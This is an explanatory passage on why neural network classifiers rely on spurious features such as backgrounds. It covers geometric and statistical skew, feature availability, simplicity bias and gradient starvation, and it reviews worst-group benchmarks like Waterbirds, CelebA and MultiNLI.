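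The maximum-margin rule ignores the spurious feature in the four-point example but uses it on real images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They first converted each image into 50,000 random features, so that a linear classifier could separate the two classes, and then added one number to represent the background. As they raised p from 0.5 to 1, the classifier's accuracy on a fully reversed test set fell steadily.

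### What counts as an easy task

There are many uninteresting ways to make a classifier fail, for example by making the test animals harder to see. To exclude them, the researchers considered only "easy-to-learn" tasks, which satisfy five constraints:

1. The core feature determines the label without error in every setting.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in every setting, so the animals in the test are no harder to recognise than those in training.
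3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature. Sand is no more common behind camels with an unclear outline than behind other camels.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
5. The input lists the core and spurious features separately instead of mixing them. (Rotating the whole input makes no difference.)

Each constraint removes a different kind of failure. Without the fourth, a classifier could get every training example right by adding up many weak spurious features, each right slightly more than half of the time. Without the fifth, even a feature unrelated to the label can reduce accuracy. The researchers showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They drew a line across one colour channel of every image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images. The accuracy of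 a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, dropped by at least about 27 percentage points. The network had been using the faint copy of the picture in that channel, which the line disturbed. When they blanked out the rest of the channel, so that the network had nothing to use there, the brighter line did not reduce accuracy.

The four-point task and the digit task both satisfy the constraints. They differ because the real digits within a class vary, and some are much harder to classify than others.

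### Geometric skew: the spurious feature saves weight

Suppose the core feature is still a single number, but it is large for a cow in full view and close to zero for one that is barely visible. To give the hardest cow a margin of 1, the weight has to be 2 if that cow's value is 0.5, and 25 if it is 0.04. Each additional training example adds a requirement, so the necessary norm can rise or stay the same but never fall. For the digits, the norm kept rising as the researchers increased the training set from 100 images to 6,400, and it also rose with training set size for CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they take the growth as an observation and don't try to prove it.

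The minority groups are small, so they tend to contain few hard examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature therefore needs a much smaller norm to fit the minority groups than to fit the whole training set. This difference is called a geometric skew.

Here is an example with B = 1. The hardest animal on its usual background has a core value of 0.04, while the hardest counterexample has a core value of 1. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 25. The alternative is to rely mostly on the background for the majority and make the core feature just strong enough to overrule it on the counterexamples:

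0.04 × w_core + w_sp ≥ 1 (hardest majority example)

1 × w_core − w_sp ≥ 1 (hardest counterexample)

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1.92 and w_sp = 0.92, with a norm of 2.13. This classifier gets every training photograph right, as does the one with a weight of 25, but its norm is less than a tenth as large. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses the background.

The researchers proved a general version for linear classifiers. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority groups with the core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole training set with them. For any easy-to-learn task with B = 1, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

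1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

(This statement is simplified. The full one has small correction terms, and its lower bound requires the minority norm to be less than about half of the majority norm.) In the example, r is 1/25, or 0.04, so the lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. When the background is reversed, the margin falls by 2 × w_sp, which is at least 1.2, so a margin of 1 becomes −0.2 or lower, a wrong answer. The true weight of 0.92 would turn it into −0.85, so the bound is loose, and for r above 0.25 it is uninformative. As the minority groups approach the size of the majority groups, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero.

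The theorem limits the weight but doesn't determine how many errors a reversal will cause, which depends on how clear the animals are. In the example, reversing the background changes the prediction only for animals with a core value below about 0.48 (0.92/1.92), so a cow in full view would still be labeled correctly on sand.

The effect can be large in ordinary data too. The researchers used a table of people's physical measurements and habits to predict whether their level of obesity was high or low. They selected a training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. A maximum-margin linear classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of test subjects who followed the pattern and 57.2% of those who broke it. The other features were sufficient for the task, since the same kind of classifier made no errors on the test set when trained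 on the original data, where public transport use was almost unrelated to obesity.

The geometric argument is only an analogy for neural networks, because their margin is harder to define. Instead of the norm, the researchers measured how far a network's weights had moved from their starting values by the time it fitted the training set, and this distance also tended to grow with the number of images. They then added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 images in ten patterns, one for each class. Half of the training images carried the pattern of their own class, and the rest carried patterns chosen regardless of class. According to the conference version of *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a ResNet's accuracy was about 84.6% on the training distribution and 72.5% on test images without the correlation. A geometric skew would produce such a drop, but the network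 was trained by ordinary gradient descent, which has its own bias that could also have contributed.

In a related experiment, researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training images bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more. The tint did not correlate with the label, so a developer who checked for that correlation would have missed the problem. But the difference between the blue and green channels contained a usable copy of the picture. In a greenish image, light and dark are swapped in that copy, so whatever the network had learned from it gave wrong answers. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

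### Statistical skew: early steps that later steps barely undo

Gradient descent would reach the maximum-margin classifier only after unlimited time, and real training stops much earlier. Stopping before then is enough to make the classifier rely on the spurious feature even on the four points, where there is no geometric skew.

At the start, when all weights are zero, every example has the same loss. The first gradient step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average of y × x. For the core feature this average is 1. For the spurious feature it is

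p × B − (1 − p) × B = (2p − 1) × B

If p = 0.9 and B = 1, the push on the spurious weight is 0.8, so after one small step the background's weight is already 80% as large as the animal's. If p = 0.5, the push is zero.

The later course of training can be calculated exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like the usual logistic loss. With very small steps and B = 1, the weights after training time t satisfy

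w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.9 this gives the following values:

| Training time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight never goes down. It levels off at ½ × ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10 for p = 0.9, where the few counterexamples, which have a higher loss, balance the many majority examples. The classifier comes to rely less on the background only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is very slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. For the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight to fall to 0.05, t would have to reach about six billion. With a stronger correlation, the spurious weight levels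 off higher, at 2.30 for p = 0.99.

The researchers call this a statistical skew. They proved that it occurs in linear classifiers trained on the exponential loss, in every easy-to-learn task without a geometric skew. The ratio of the spurious part of the score to the core part shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly the higher p is.

This does not reduce accuracy on the four points, because the core weight is always the larger of the two. It can cause errors when test examples have a weaker core feature or a stronger background. After t = 1,000, the model would misclassify any animal with a core value below 0.17 if the background conflicted with it.

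In real data the two skews usually occur together, so the researchers separated them experimentally. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with the opposite feature. They trained a network on these 60,000 images as a control. For a second training set, they duplicated images from the majority group until it outnumbered the minority group by 10 to 1. An exact duplicate adds no new requirement on the margin, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same and only the statistical skew changes. Networks trained on the duplicated data did worse than the control when the researchers changed the strength of the spurious feature or its correlation with the label. The same happened with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines.

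This is good evidence that statistical skew affects real networks, since the two training sets contained the same distinct images. But the control ResNet wasn't completely robust, even though its data had neither skew. The researchers proved that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature when the task is easy to learn and has neither skew. The control result suggests that this guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

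### Larger models and minority groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a larger network can do worse on the minority groups, even though it has room for both features. They enlarged models far beyond the size needed to fit every training example, which is known as overparameterisation, and gave the minority examples extra weight in the loss. As the models grew, average test error fell, but error on the minority groups could rise. How much it rose depended on how far the majority outnumbered the minority and how noisy the core feature was compared with the spurious one.

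Their explanation again compares what each solution requires. A large model can memorise an awkward example by attaching a small weight to some accidental detail of that image. It could follow the core feature and memorise the examples in which noise makes that feature misleading, or follow the spurious feature and memorise the counterexamples. If there are fewer counterexamples, the second option needs less memorisation and a smaller norm, but the memorised counterexamples don't help with new ones. A smaller model can't memorise as many examples, so giving the minority more weight forces it to use the core feature. The extra weight does little in a model that already fits every minority example.

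Sagawa and colleagues proved their result for a linear model, and their proof requires the core feature to be noisy. The geometric skew involves a similar reduction in weight norm, but it occurs even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In that case, the classifier uses the core feature to classify the counterexamples correctly instead of memorising them.

The effect of size isn't universal, since a much larger network can depend less on a spurious feature than a small one. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around CIFAR-10 images, so that 95% of the training images had the border colour assigned to their class. On test images without borders, a small convolutional network with about 288,000 parameters scored 61.6%, and a ResNet with 11.2 million parameters scored 69.8%. Each score comes from a single run,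 and the networks differ in design as well as size. Testing on images without borders is also easier than giving them the border colour of a wrong class.

### Whether longer training removes the reliance

In the linear calculation, the background loses influence gradually, and events always happen in the same order. Neural networks can change more abruptly because they have to build the core feature out of pixels before they can use it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. It learned the colour quickly early in training, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise unrelated to the label increased the network's reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

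*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where the process can be followed mathematically. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal (the "exclusive or", XOR). The third number is the spurious feature, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them, but it can copy the third directly. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh random batches.

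Both features grow geometrically at first, but the initial push on the core feature is smaller by a factor of about √d (10 for d = 100), so the spurious feature becomes larger. Once the spurious feature determines the network's answers, most training examples have a small loss and contribute little to the gradient, which nearly stops the core feature from growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is small enough (it must shrink towards zero as d grows), accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples. This remains true after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. Unlike the theorems about the two skews, this one applies to a nonlinear network.

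The outcome can change if counterexamples make up a fixed share λ of the data. With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the network still follows only the spurious feature. Its margins are about equal and opposite in the two groups, and they grow until they reach +2.2 on the majority and −2.2 on the counterexamples. Each majority example then has a pull of 0.1 and each counterexample a pull of 0.9. The two groups pull in opposite directions on the spurious feature, and each group's share of the data times its pull per example is the same (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so the pulls cancel and the feature stops growing. Both groups pull in the same direction on the core feature, so it keeps growing and may eventually overtake the spurious one.

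For an idealised network with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the time this takes:

time = ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Here s is the initial strength of the core feature. With s = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, roughly as in their simulations, the core feature overtakes the spurious one after about 370 steps if 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 1,700 steps if 1% are, and 11,400 steps if 0.1% are. These figures are more reliable for comparison than as exact step counts. In a simulated run of a ten-neuron network with 10% counterexamples, the core feature was still strongly suppressed in the later phase of training. With a larger share of counterexamples, it did overtake the spurious feature, although some neurons still encoded the spurious one.

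Li and colleagues instead attribute the change to randomness in training. They argue that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the spurious feature, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. Their proof assumes that the network has already split into separate parts for the two features and that the core feature always predicts the label correctly, which isn't true of the digit's shape in the original Colored MNIST. Their experimental finding about batch size may well hold more widely. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on random batches, though large ones, and it never stops using the spurious feature when counterexamples are rare enough.

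Truong and Truong attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They assume that a network relying on the spurious feature has larger weights than one relying on the core feature, so weight decay gradually moves the network from the spurious feature to the core one. Geometric skew gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In the example with one hidden cow, the core-only solution has a norm of 25 and the one that uses the background has a norm of 2.13, so weight decay would favour the background. One of the paper's own arguments also contradicts the assumption, because it requires the spurious solution to have the smaller norm.

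Its experimental results are mixed. The small convolutional network scored 58% to 69% on images without borders when weight decay was weak, 55% to 58% when it was intermediate and 26% to 44% when it was strong. But the ResNet did best at an intermediate setting, with 69.8% compared with 60.0% for weaker and 49.5% for stronger weight decay. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, worst-group accuracy was between about 7% and 9% at every setting. Weight decay probably helps in some cases and not in others. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* recommends it against statistical skew because it speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin classifier. This is useful only if that classifier ignores the spurious feature.

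The share of counterexamples had a clearer effect. Truong and Truong kept weight decay fixed and varied how often the border matched the class in training. The small network's accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the border matched in 50% of the training images, 74.8% at 80%, and 58.5% at 95%. When the border always matched, accuracy was still only 10.2% after 200 passes through the training data, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

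## Which of several predictive features a network prefers

When the coloured border matched the class in every training image, the border and the object predicted the label equally well, yet the network learned only the border. Researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. Predictivity is therefore only part of the explanation. A border in one solid colour is highly available, while the outline of a frog is much less so because the network has to assemble it from many pixels.

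### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, created artificial data in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the spurious feature (the paper says "shortcut") and one for the core feature. For a label y of +1 or −1, they are

z_sp = y × μ_sp + noise

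z_core = y × μ_core + noise

The noise in each feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each feature predicts the label, and μ determines how often that prediction is right. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network doesn't see these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

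x = α_sp × z_sp × v_sp + α_core × z_core × v_core

where v_sp and v_core are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the amplification. Raising α_sp makes the spurious feature a larger part of the input without changing how often it is right, much as a background can take up most of a photograph. The second way to change availability is nesting, which means passing a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. Nesting preserves the information, but the trained network has to undo those layers to get at it.

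After training, the researchers tested each network on 900 probes that evenly covered the combinations of z_sp and z_core, including many where the two features indicate different labels. Let m_sp be the share of probes on which the network's answer matches the sign of z_sp, and m_core the same share for z_core. If both shares are at least one half, the paper's measure of reliance on the spurious feature is equivalent to

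reliance = 2 × (m_sp − m_core)

It is +1 for a network that uses only the spurious feature and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Since even the less predictive feature can carry some useful information, a network should often rely on it a little. The researchers therefore subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

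Networks with eight layers preferred the more amplified feature when both features had a predictivity of 0.9. They also had a shortcut bias when the spurious feature was 64 times as amplified as the core feature but had a predictivity of only 0.85, compared with 0.9 for the core feature. Hermann and colleagues describe such results as a preference for the less predictive feature, but "preference" can be misleading here, because a biased network may still follow the core feature on most of the probes where the two conflict. With these predictivities, the optimal classifier follows the spurious feature on about 16% of those probes. The paper illustrates one trained network with a bias of 0.53, which at these predictivities would mean following the spurious feature on about 43% of them, far more than is optimal but still less than half. When the predictivities are equal, the optimal classifier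 treats the features equally, so any positive bias is a preference in the ordinary sense.

Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Among networks with one hidden layer, linear ones were relatively unbiased, while those with a standard nonlinear step (ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) were clearly biased. In a separate experiment, networks preferred a feature near the surface to a deeply nested one.

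A linear network can compensate for an amplified feature by giving it a proportionally smaller weight. The features in these data are noisy, so there is a single best way to combine them, and rescaling a feature doesn't change how much it should contribute to the prediction. But training has to run long enough to find that combination, which is difficult when the scales are as unequal as in Aubin and colleagues' cow and camel simulation.

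Hermann and colleagues analysed a very wide nonlinear network with one hidden layer and derived a rule for the direction of its bias. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α × μ. It would therefore favour a feature with predictivity 0.85 over one with 0.9 if the first feature's amplification were more than 1.24 times as large (1.28/1.04). The rule doesn't determine the size of the bias. Its derivation also assumes that the features contain very little noise, in which case both would nearly always be right. The 1.24 figure therefore illustrates the trade-off and isn't a threshold to expect in experiments.

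The researchers repeated the test with images. A circle represented the spurious feature and a square the core feature, and the colour of each shape depended on its feature's value. When the two features were equally predictive, an 18-layer ResNet relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so their size may explain part of their influence.

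### Simplicity bias

A similar explanation is that networks prefer simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works for most pictures but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape is almost always right.

The paper counts a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples have values above 0.1 and all negative ones have values below −0.1, the boundary needs one piece. In a 5-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the line, so the boundary needs four. Both features determine the label perfectly, and networks learn 5-slab features quickly in practice.

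Shah and colleagues put one simple feature and many complex ones in the same dataset, then tested which ones the trained networks used. When they replaced the simple feature of each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, leaving the complex features intact, accuracy fell to 50%. When they instead randomised the complex features and kept the simple one, accuracy did not change. The networks therefore relied only on the simple feature. Both tests gave the same results on images made by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. The networks classified these images by the digit and ignored the vehicle.

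In another dataset, the simple feature was less predictive than the complex ones. For 10% of the examples, its value was random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. A classifier using only this feature can reach 95% accuracy, because it has to guess on those examples and gets half of them right. A classifier using any one of the complex features can reach 100%. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature. This lowers accuracy even on new data from the training distribution, so an ordinary held-out test could reveal the problem, but only if the developer knew that a higher score was possible.

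Two common remedies, combining the predictions of several networks and training a network on inputs altered to fool it (adversarial training), did not remove the bias on these datasets. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. The all-or-nothing result may well be specific to their data, because the networks in Hermann and colleagues' experiments generally used both features.

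An untrained network has random weights, but its internal values already depend on the input. The linear decodability of a feature, such as an object's colour, is how well a linear classifier can recover it from those values. According to Hermann and colleagues' summary of Hermann and Lampinen (2020), networks trained on images with two equally predictive features typically came to represent the one that was more linearly decodable before training. In some cases, they relied on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related to it.

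### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proposed a mechanism, gradient starvation, that could make a network strongly prefer a feature it began learning only slightly earlier than the others. Once the network has used one feature to lower the loss, little gradient remains for learning the rest, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task.

With the logistic loss, an example's gradient is scaled by the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. This scaling factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the network assigns both labels the same probability. If the background alone lets the network assign the right label a probability of 0.99, the factor drops to 0.01. The gradient for learning the animal's shape also becomes 50 times smaller, although the network may have learned almost nothing about shape.

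Suppose that background and shape both always give the right label, but the background's values are three times as large. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and trains by gradient descent in very small steps. The background's weight grows three times as fast as the shape's, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the score, so the background contributes nine times as much to the margin. The last column of the table gives the shape's contribution in a classifier trained on shape alone.

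| Training time | Background's contribution | Shape's contribution | Shape's contribution without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 8.29 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

At time 100, the classifier trained on shape alone is 99% confident in the right answer. The classifier trained on both features is only 67% confident if the background disappears from the test images. If the background's correlation with the label reverses, this classifier's margin is 0.69 − 6.21 = −5.52, and it confidently gives the wrong answer. Further training barely helps, because the shape's contribution alongside the background would not reach 4.57 until about time 7 × 10¹⁸.

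Both features always predict the label correctly here, so no single weighting of them is best, unlike in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. Amplification therefore matters even for a linear classifier. Counterexamples would change the outcome because they would keep shifting the classifier towards the shape.

Gradient starvation fits Shah and colleagues' results when all features are perfectly predictive. It fits less well on the dataset with the noisy simple feature, which doesn't help with 10% of the examples. The loss on those examples should stay high and keep training the network to use the complex features. Perhaps large networks memorise those examples instead, as Sagawa and colleagues found with minority groups. According to Hermann and colleagues, the theory also combines predictivity and availability into a single measure of a feature's strength, so it can't be used to separate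 their effects.

### Texture and shape

Texture and shape are a good test of these ideas because both usually indicate what an object in an ordinary photograph is. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify by texture, while people classify solid objects by shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, which has a cat's shape but wrinkled skin that looks more like an elephant's.

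Availability is a plausible explanation for the texture bias. Fur is visible in almost any small patch of a cat, so a network can detect it with small filters and add up the results. The network has to relate parts that are far apart to recognise the cat's outline. Tartaglini and colleagues (2022), whose work Hermann and colleagues describe, showed trained networks images in which the shape belonged to one class and the texture, which also filled the background, belonged to another. The more they faded the background texture, the more often the networks classified by shape. Part of the apparent texture bias in such tests may therefore come from how much of the image the texture covers.

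In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated the overall shape of an object from the local details of its contour. Disrupting the overall shape while keeping the local details reduced people's accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local contours caused people no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects accurately. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used some local shape information but had no access to global shape.

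More recent networks still do worse than people at recognizing objects by shape. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and some were filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

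Silhouettes contain no texture, so a network's failure to recognise them is evidence that it is bad at recognising shape, but doesn't directly show which feature it would follow if both were present. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used images in which texture and shape conflict. When only the outer contour conveyed shape, five high-performing networks named the object matching the shape in 35% of trials, the object matching the texture in 27%, and neither in nearly 40%. Unlike the networks, people were told which of the two to name, and they identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The human figures therefore measure ability, not preference, and the clearest difference between people and networks in this study is how well they recognise shape.

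Researchers disagree about whether networks prefer texture to shape because of their design or their training. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks causes this bias, and that more data won't fix it. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that networks become shape-based if their training images imitate the development of human vision. This suggests that training matters a great deal, but it doesn't refute Kayyam's claim about purely feed-forward convolutional networks.

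A network can recognise shape without giving up texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested networks on images that arrange the same local pieces into different objects. A control network that can only use small regions scored no better than chance, so a good score requires using the overall arrangement. Networks that scored higher also tended to rely more on the foreground and to cope better with noise. The paper recommends designs and training methods that combine local texture with global shape.

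### Whether the explanation is circular

It is circular to explain a network's use of the background by saying that the background was more available, if the only evidence for its availability is that the network used it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird, but at that point their only evidence was the networks' behaviour.

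They then tested the conclusion by editing the photographs. They enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. Each edit should make the bird easier to use or the background harder to use. As predicted, networks trained on the edited images classified more of the conflicting images by the bird. This result supports the conclusion because the prediction could have failed. But some of the edits may also change predictivity. If heavy noise makes it impossible to tell a lake from a forest in some images, the background also gives the right label less often. This objection applies less to turning the background grey or enlarging the bird a little.

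Several measures avoid circularity because researchers can determine them before training, so each could have predicted the wrong feature. In the artificial data, the experimenter sets the amplification and the nesting. The number of straight pieces in Shah and colleagues' definition depends only on the data. Linear decodability is measured on an untrained network.

The two measures don't always agree, however. Shrinking a simple feature to a thousandth of its size makes it less available in Hermann and colleagues' sense but doesn't change its number of straight pieces. If one feature is simple but faint and another is complex but strong, counting pieces isn't enough to predict which one a network will use. The count is also hard to apply to photographs, since nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary between cats and dogs would need in pixel space. Even for the images that combine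 digits with vehicles, Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the simpler feature by analogy with their artificial data.

Availability also depends on the network. In the task with stars and moons, one network relied on location, which a convolutional network could not have used. A simplicity ranking that ignores the network can't explain this difference. For photographs, linear decodability is probably the most useful of these measures, because a researcher can test the network itself and record a prediction before training it. But someone still has to name the candidate features and label them in images, and Hermann and Lampinen found only that networks typically rely on the more decodable feature.

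## How reliance is measured: benchmarks that break or reverse the correlation

Once researchers have named a candidate feature, they can measure how much a trained network relies on it in three ways. They can compute the network's accuracy on a test set where the feature's correlation with the label is reversed, or its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. They can also change only the spurious feature in each input and record how much the output changes.

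### Three measurements that can disagree

Suppose again that half of the test photographs show cows and half show camels, with the usual background in 95% of the ordinary test set and 5% of the reversed one. The table below gives the accuracies of three invented classifiers. Its last column assumes that moving an animal to an unusual background never corrects a classifier's mistake.

| Classifier | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on sand | Camel on grass | Ordinary test | Reversed test | Worst group | Answers that change when the background is swapped |
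|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by grass and sand | 98% | 70% | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 71.4% | 70% | 28% |
| Misled by sand only | 98% | 42% | 98% | 98% | 96.6% | 71.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Ignores the background, bad at camels | 99% | 99% | 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 70% | 0% |

The two classifiers that use the background differ only in worst-group accuracy, because the other measurements average over cows and camels. The classifier that ignores the background has the same worst-group accuracy as the one misled by both backgrounds. Low worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on the background, since a group can also be hard for other reasons.

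Reliance on a feature is the change in output when that feature changes and the others stay fixed, and editing the input comes closest to measuring this. Editing can also reveal reliance that causes no errors, as when swapping the background lowers the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.60. But it is hard to edit one feature without changing anything else. If a pasted background leaves a visible edge around the animal, the network may be responding to the edge.

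A reversed test measures accuracy on one particular mixture of the four groups, whereas worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound for any mixture. The accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A developer who doesn't know how common cows on sand will be can therefore use this bound, provided that the photographs within each group don't change in other ways.

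### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into groups by label and spurious feature, using three benchmarks. Researchers still use all three, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026).

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird such as a gull, or waterfowl such as a mallard) or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

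| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Waterbirds on land are rare both because most waterbirds in the dataset are pictured on water and because it has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. A network that answers "landbird" whenever the bird is unclear will do badly on this group even if it ignores the background, so low accuracy here does not by itself show that a network relies on the background.

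In the test set, half of the birds of each kind appear on land and half on water, so the correlation is broken but not reversed. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few counterexamples. With only 56 images, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. To estimate average accuracy on the training distribution, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

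The celebrity portraits in the earlier example of hair colour (blond or dark) and gender come from CelebA. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men, the smallest group. These are real photographs, so the researchers couldn't make more of the rare ones for the test set.

Each example in MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, has a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who produced the data tended to use negation in contradictory hypotheses. Sagawa and colleagues split the examples into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailed hypotheses with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples (0.7%).

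Negation is less clearly a spurious feature than a pasted background is. Deleting "never" from a hypothesis usually changes the right answer, and Holstege and colleagues point out that a classifier may need negation words to recognise entailment. A classifier relies on a spurious correlation when it treats a negation word by itself as a sign of contradiction.

### Results of ordinary training

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet on the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on MultiNLI. The table shows ERM's average accuracy, then its worst-group accuracy. "Strong penalty" means a much larger penalty on the size of the weights than usual. "Stopped early" means only one pass through the training images for the ResNet and a small fixed number of passes for BERT.

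| Benchmark | Standard settings | Strong penalty | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 95.7% / 21.3% | 93.8% / 6.7% |
| CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 95.8% / 37.8% | 94.6% / 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | – | 82.8% / 66.0% |

With standard settings, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, including the counterexamples, but still misclassified many new counterexamples. Measuring training accuracy by group would therefore not have revealed the problem.

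Average accuracy on Waterbirds varies by less than four points between the three settings, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than 50. On CelebA, the setting with the highest average accuracy does not have the highest worst-group accuracy. A network with a strong penalty or little training can't fit every example, and ERM then produces low accuracy on the smallest group, because errors there add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7% even on the training images.

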